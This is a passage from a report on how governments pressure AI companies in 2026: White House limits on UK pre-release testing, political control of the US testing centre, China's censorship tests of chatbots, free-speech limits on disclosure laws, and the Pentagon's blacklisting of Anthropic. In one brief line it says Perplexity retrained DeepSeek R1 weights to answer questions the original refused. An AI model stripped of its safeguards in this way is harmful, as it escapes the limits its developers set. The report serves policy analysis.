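By September the White House was also trying to control which government tested a model first. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

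Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

The director also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That could mean American testers had finished with Astra first, or that the White House applied its policy less consistently than the official claimed. Anthropic might have limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations for its own security reasons rather than to obey the request, although it said it was coordinating with the government on wider access.

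enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, describes the companies' choice as withholding models from AISI or risking the White House's displeasure. Anthropic knew what that displeasure could cost. In June, a single letter about foreign access had taken two of its models away from all its customers.

The White House soon changed its mind. American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on the Telegraph's reporting. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced it on 12 October.

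NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how long the arrangement would last, said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about permanence. AISI's access had always depended on the companies' goodwill, and now it clearly depended on the American government's too. A British law requiring companies to share their models wouldn't fully solve this, because an American order could forbid the sharing.

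### Who the American testers answer to

The White House has also restricted its own testers. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of new testing agreements.

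CAISI kept testing models for the government, so the silence kept information from the public but not from officials. A company with a bad result might have welcomed that, but OpenAI had argued for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. The Journal's sources describe a struggle inside the administration, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing and other officials thought CAISI was already doing the work.

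The centre was in a poor position to resist. The White House had forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April. His replacement resigned after a few months. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

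The same report, citing two former government officials who knew about the discussions, said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. In October The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays that story, says a White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

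The two stories rely on different sources and broadly agree, which makes the move towards the White House fairly credible. Neither reports that anyone changed a test result or used one to extract a concession from a company. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that testers closer to the president would have more influence and might get more money. Both could happen, because a tester with the president's attention can get a danger fixed faster but would also find it harder to publish something that embarrassed the president.

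### China's political tests

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to chatbots and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or damages the country's image, among other things. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

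A technical document from February 2024, the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets thresholds for the assessment. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes.

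A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, because the chatbot has to say something about the political system. In another test, reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of its answers acceptable.

The Financial Times described the process in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). Officials from the internet regulator asked companies' models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers and guessed what to change, and the process took months. A company in that position has reason to block more than the officials would have asked for.

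Models from China do avoid these subjects more often. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more of them and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they did respond. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. (CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it published the finding, so others could dispute it.)

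The test is only one possible cause of the censorship. Models trained on Chinese websites learn from text that censors have already filtered, and a Chinese company would fear punishment for a subversive chatbot even without a test before launch. But some of the censorship is plainly deliberate. In January 2025, reporters watched DeepSeek's app begin to answer sensitive questions and then delete the text, so a separate filter must have removed it.

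China is the clearest case of inspection itself giving officials power over a company, since they can keep a chatbot off the market until they approve of its answers. They have less power over a copy of the model that someone else holds. After DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the original avoided.

### When disclosure becomes pressure on speech

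American companies can argue in court that a law requiring them to disclose information violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sets out this argument as it applies to social media and other online publishers in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022).

Goldman argues that a reporting requirement can change what a publisher prints even if the state never imposes a penalty. Suppose a state makes a social network report how many posts it removes as hate speech. The company knows that the state's attorney general will read the figure, so it may remove more or fewer posts to reach a number he will like. If he doubts the figure, he can demand the company's emails and question individual decisions. He can also investigate only the networks whose politics he dislikes.

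In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made large social media companies tell the attorney general whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other contested categories, and how they dealt with such posts. The court said this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects, so the state had to show that the law was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. It found that the law probably failed that test. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those requirements, but companies still had to publish their terms of service.

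The month before the X ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement in another California law. The requirement would have made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk. An AI company could try to use the same reasoning against a law that makes it assess what its chatbot might say.

However, governments have long required companies to publish facts about their products, as they do with food labels. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set standards.

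Much AI safety reporting is more like publishing crash test results than stating views on hate speech, because it covers facts such as how many security incidents a company had or whether it ran the hacking tests it promised. A company's view that the remaining risk is "acceptable" is closer to an opinion, so a law that forced the company to defend that view in public would be easier to challenge. Companies would have an even stronger case against a requirement to report how their chatbots handle political arguments.

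Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but that wasn't a final decision. Publishing a summary of training data is also very different from having a company's safety decisions audited.

Courts can also stop officials from using an inquiry to punish speech. In August 2025, a judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting about X. The agency sent the same kind of demand to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but neither the subject of those demands nor the reports about them suggest a similar motive.

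The closest precedent for a private request from an inspector is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA said that New York's insurance regulator had privately offered to go easy on Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's free speech claim to proceed. Lloyd's had complied with the regulator, and the case reached court because the NRA lost its insurance and had a reason to sue.

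### The Pentagon's blacklist

The Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, put heavy pressure on the company without auditing anything. It wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in February 2026 that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

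The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, and it can stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that the government had acted illegally. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an American news report, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government.

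On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law concerned the company's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

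Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

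Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep its ban under the 2018 law, and Lin's ruling against the other designation stands.

The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon's leverage did not come from a secret test result. The former officials warn that companies will be less willing to adopt safeguards if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. The ruling could also make companies less open with auditors about their safeguards.

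Anthropic resisted the Pentagon but satisfied the Commerce Department in less than three weeks. Cost probably explains part of the difference, since the export order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, while the Pentagon's ban affected one customer and its contractors. Anthropic could also satisfy the Commerce Department by improving a filter, whereas accepting the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would have meant dropping limits it had publicly defended.

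### Requests that nobody hears about

The public hears about only some of officials' requests to companies. Suppose officials make 20 requests in a year. Companies quietly agree to 17, and the other three become public because a company sues or an employee leaks a memo. Someone who studied only those three would think that such requests were rare and that companies usually resisted them.

The known American cases came to light in much this way. The disappearance of Fable 5 was obvious to users, and leaks and unnamed officials revealed the requests about GPT-5.6 and AISI. A request like the one for a more flattering chatbot would leave much less evidence, because users could easily attribute slightly different answers to an ordinary update.

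Observers can also easily see pressure where there was none. A company that delays a model after meeting officials may have done so for its own reasons. The people who know why are mostly the officials and the company's managers, and both may prefer to call the decision voluntary.

The American cases are good evidence that the government can influence who gets a new model and when. No officials in these cases publicly used a safety test to change a model's political answers, as officials do in China. This is somewhat reassuring, because AI companies leaked a good deal in 2026 and a large secret effort would have been hard to hide, though a few quiet requests would have been much easier.
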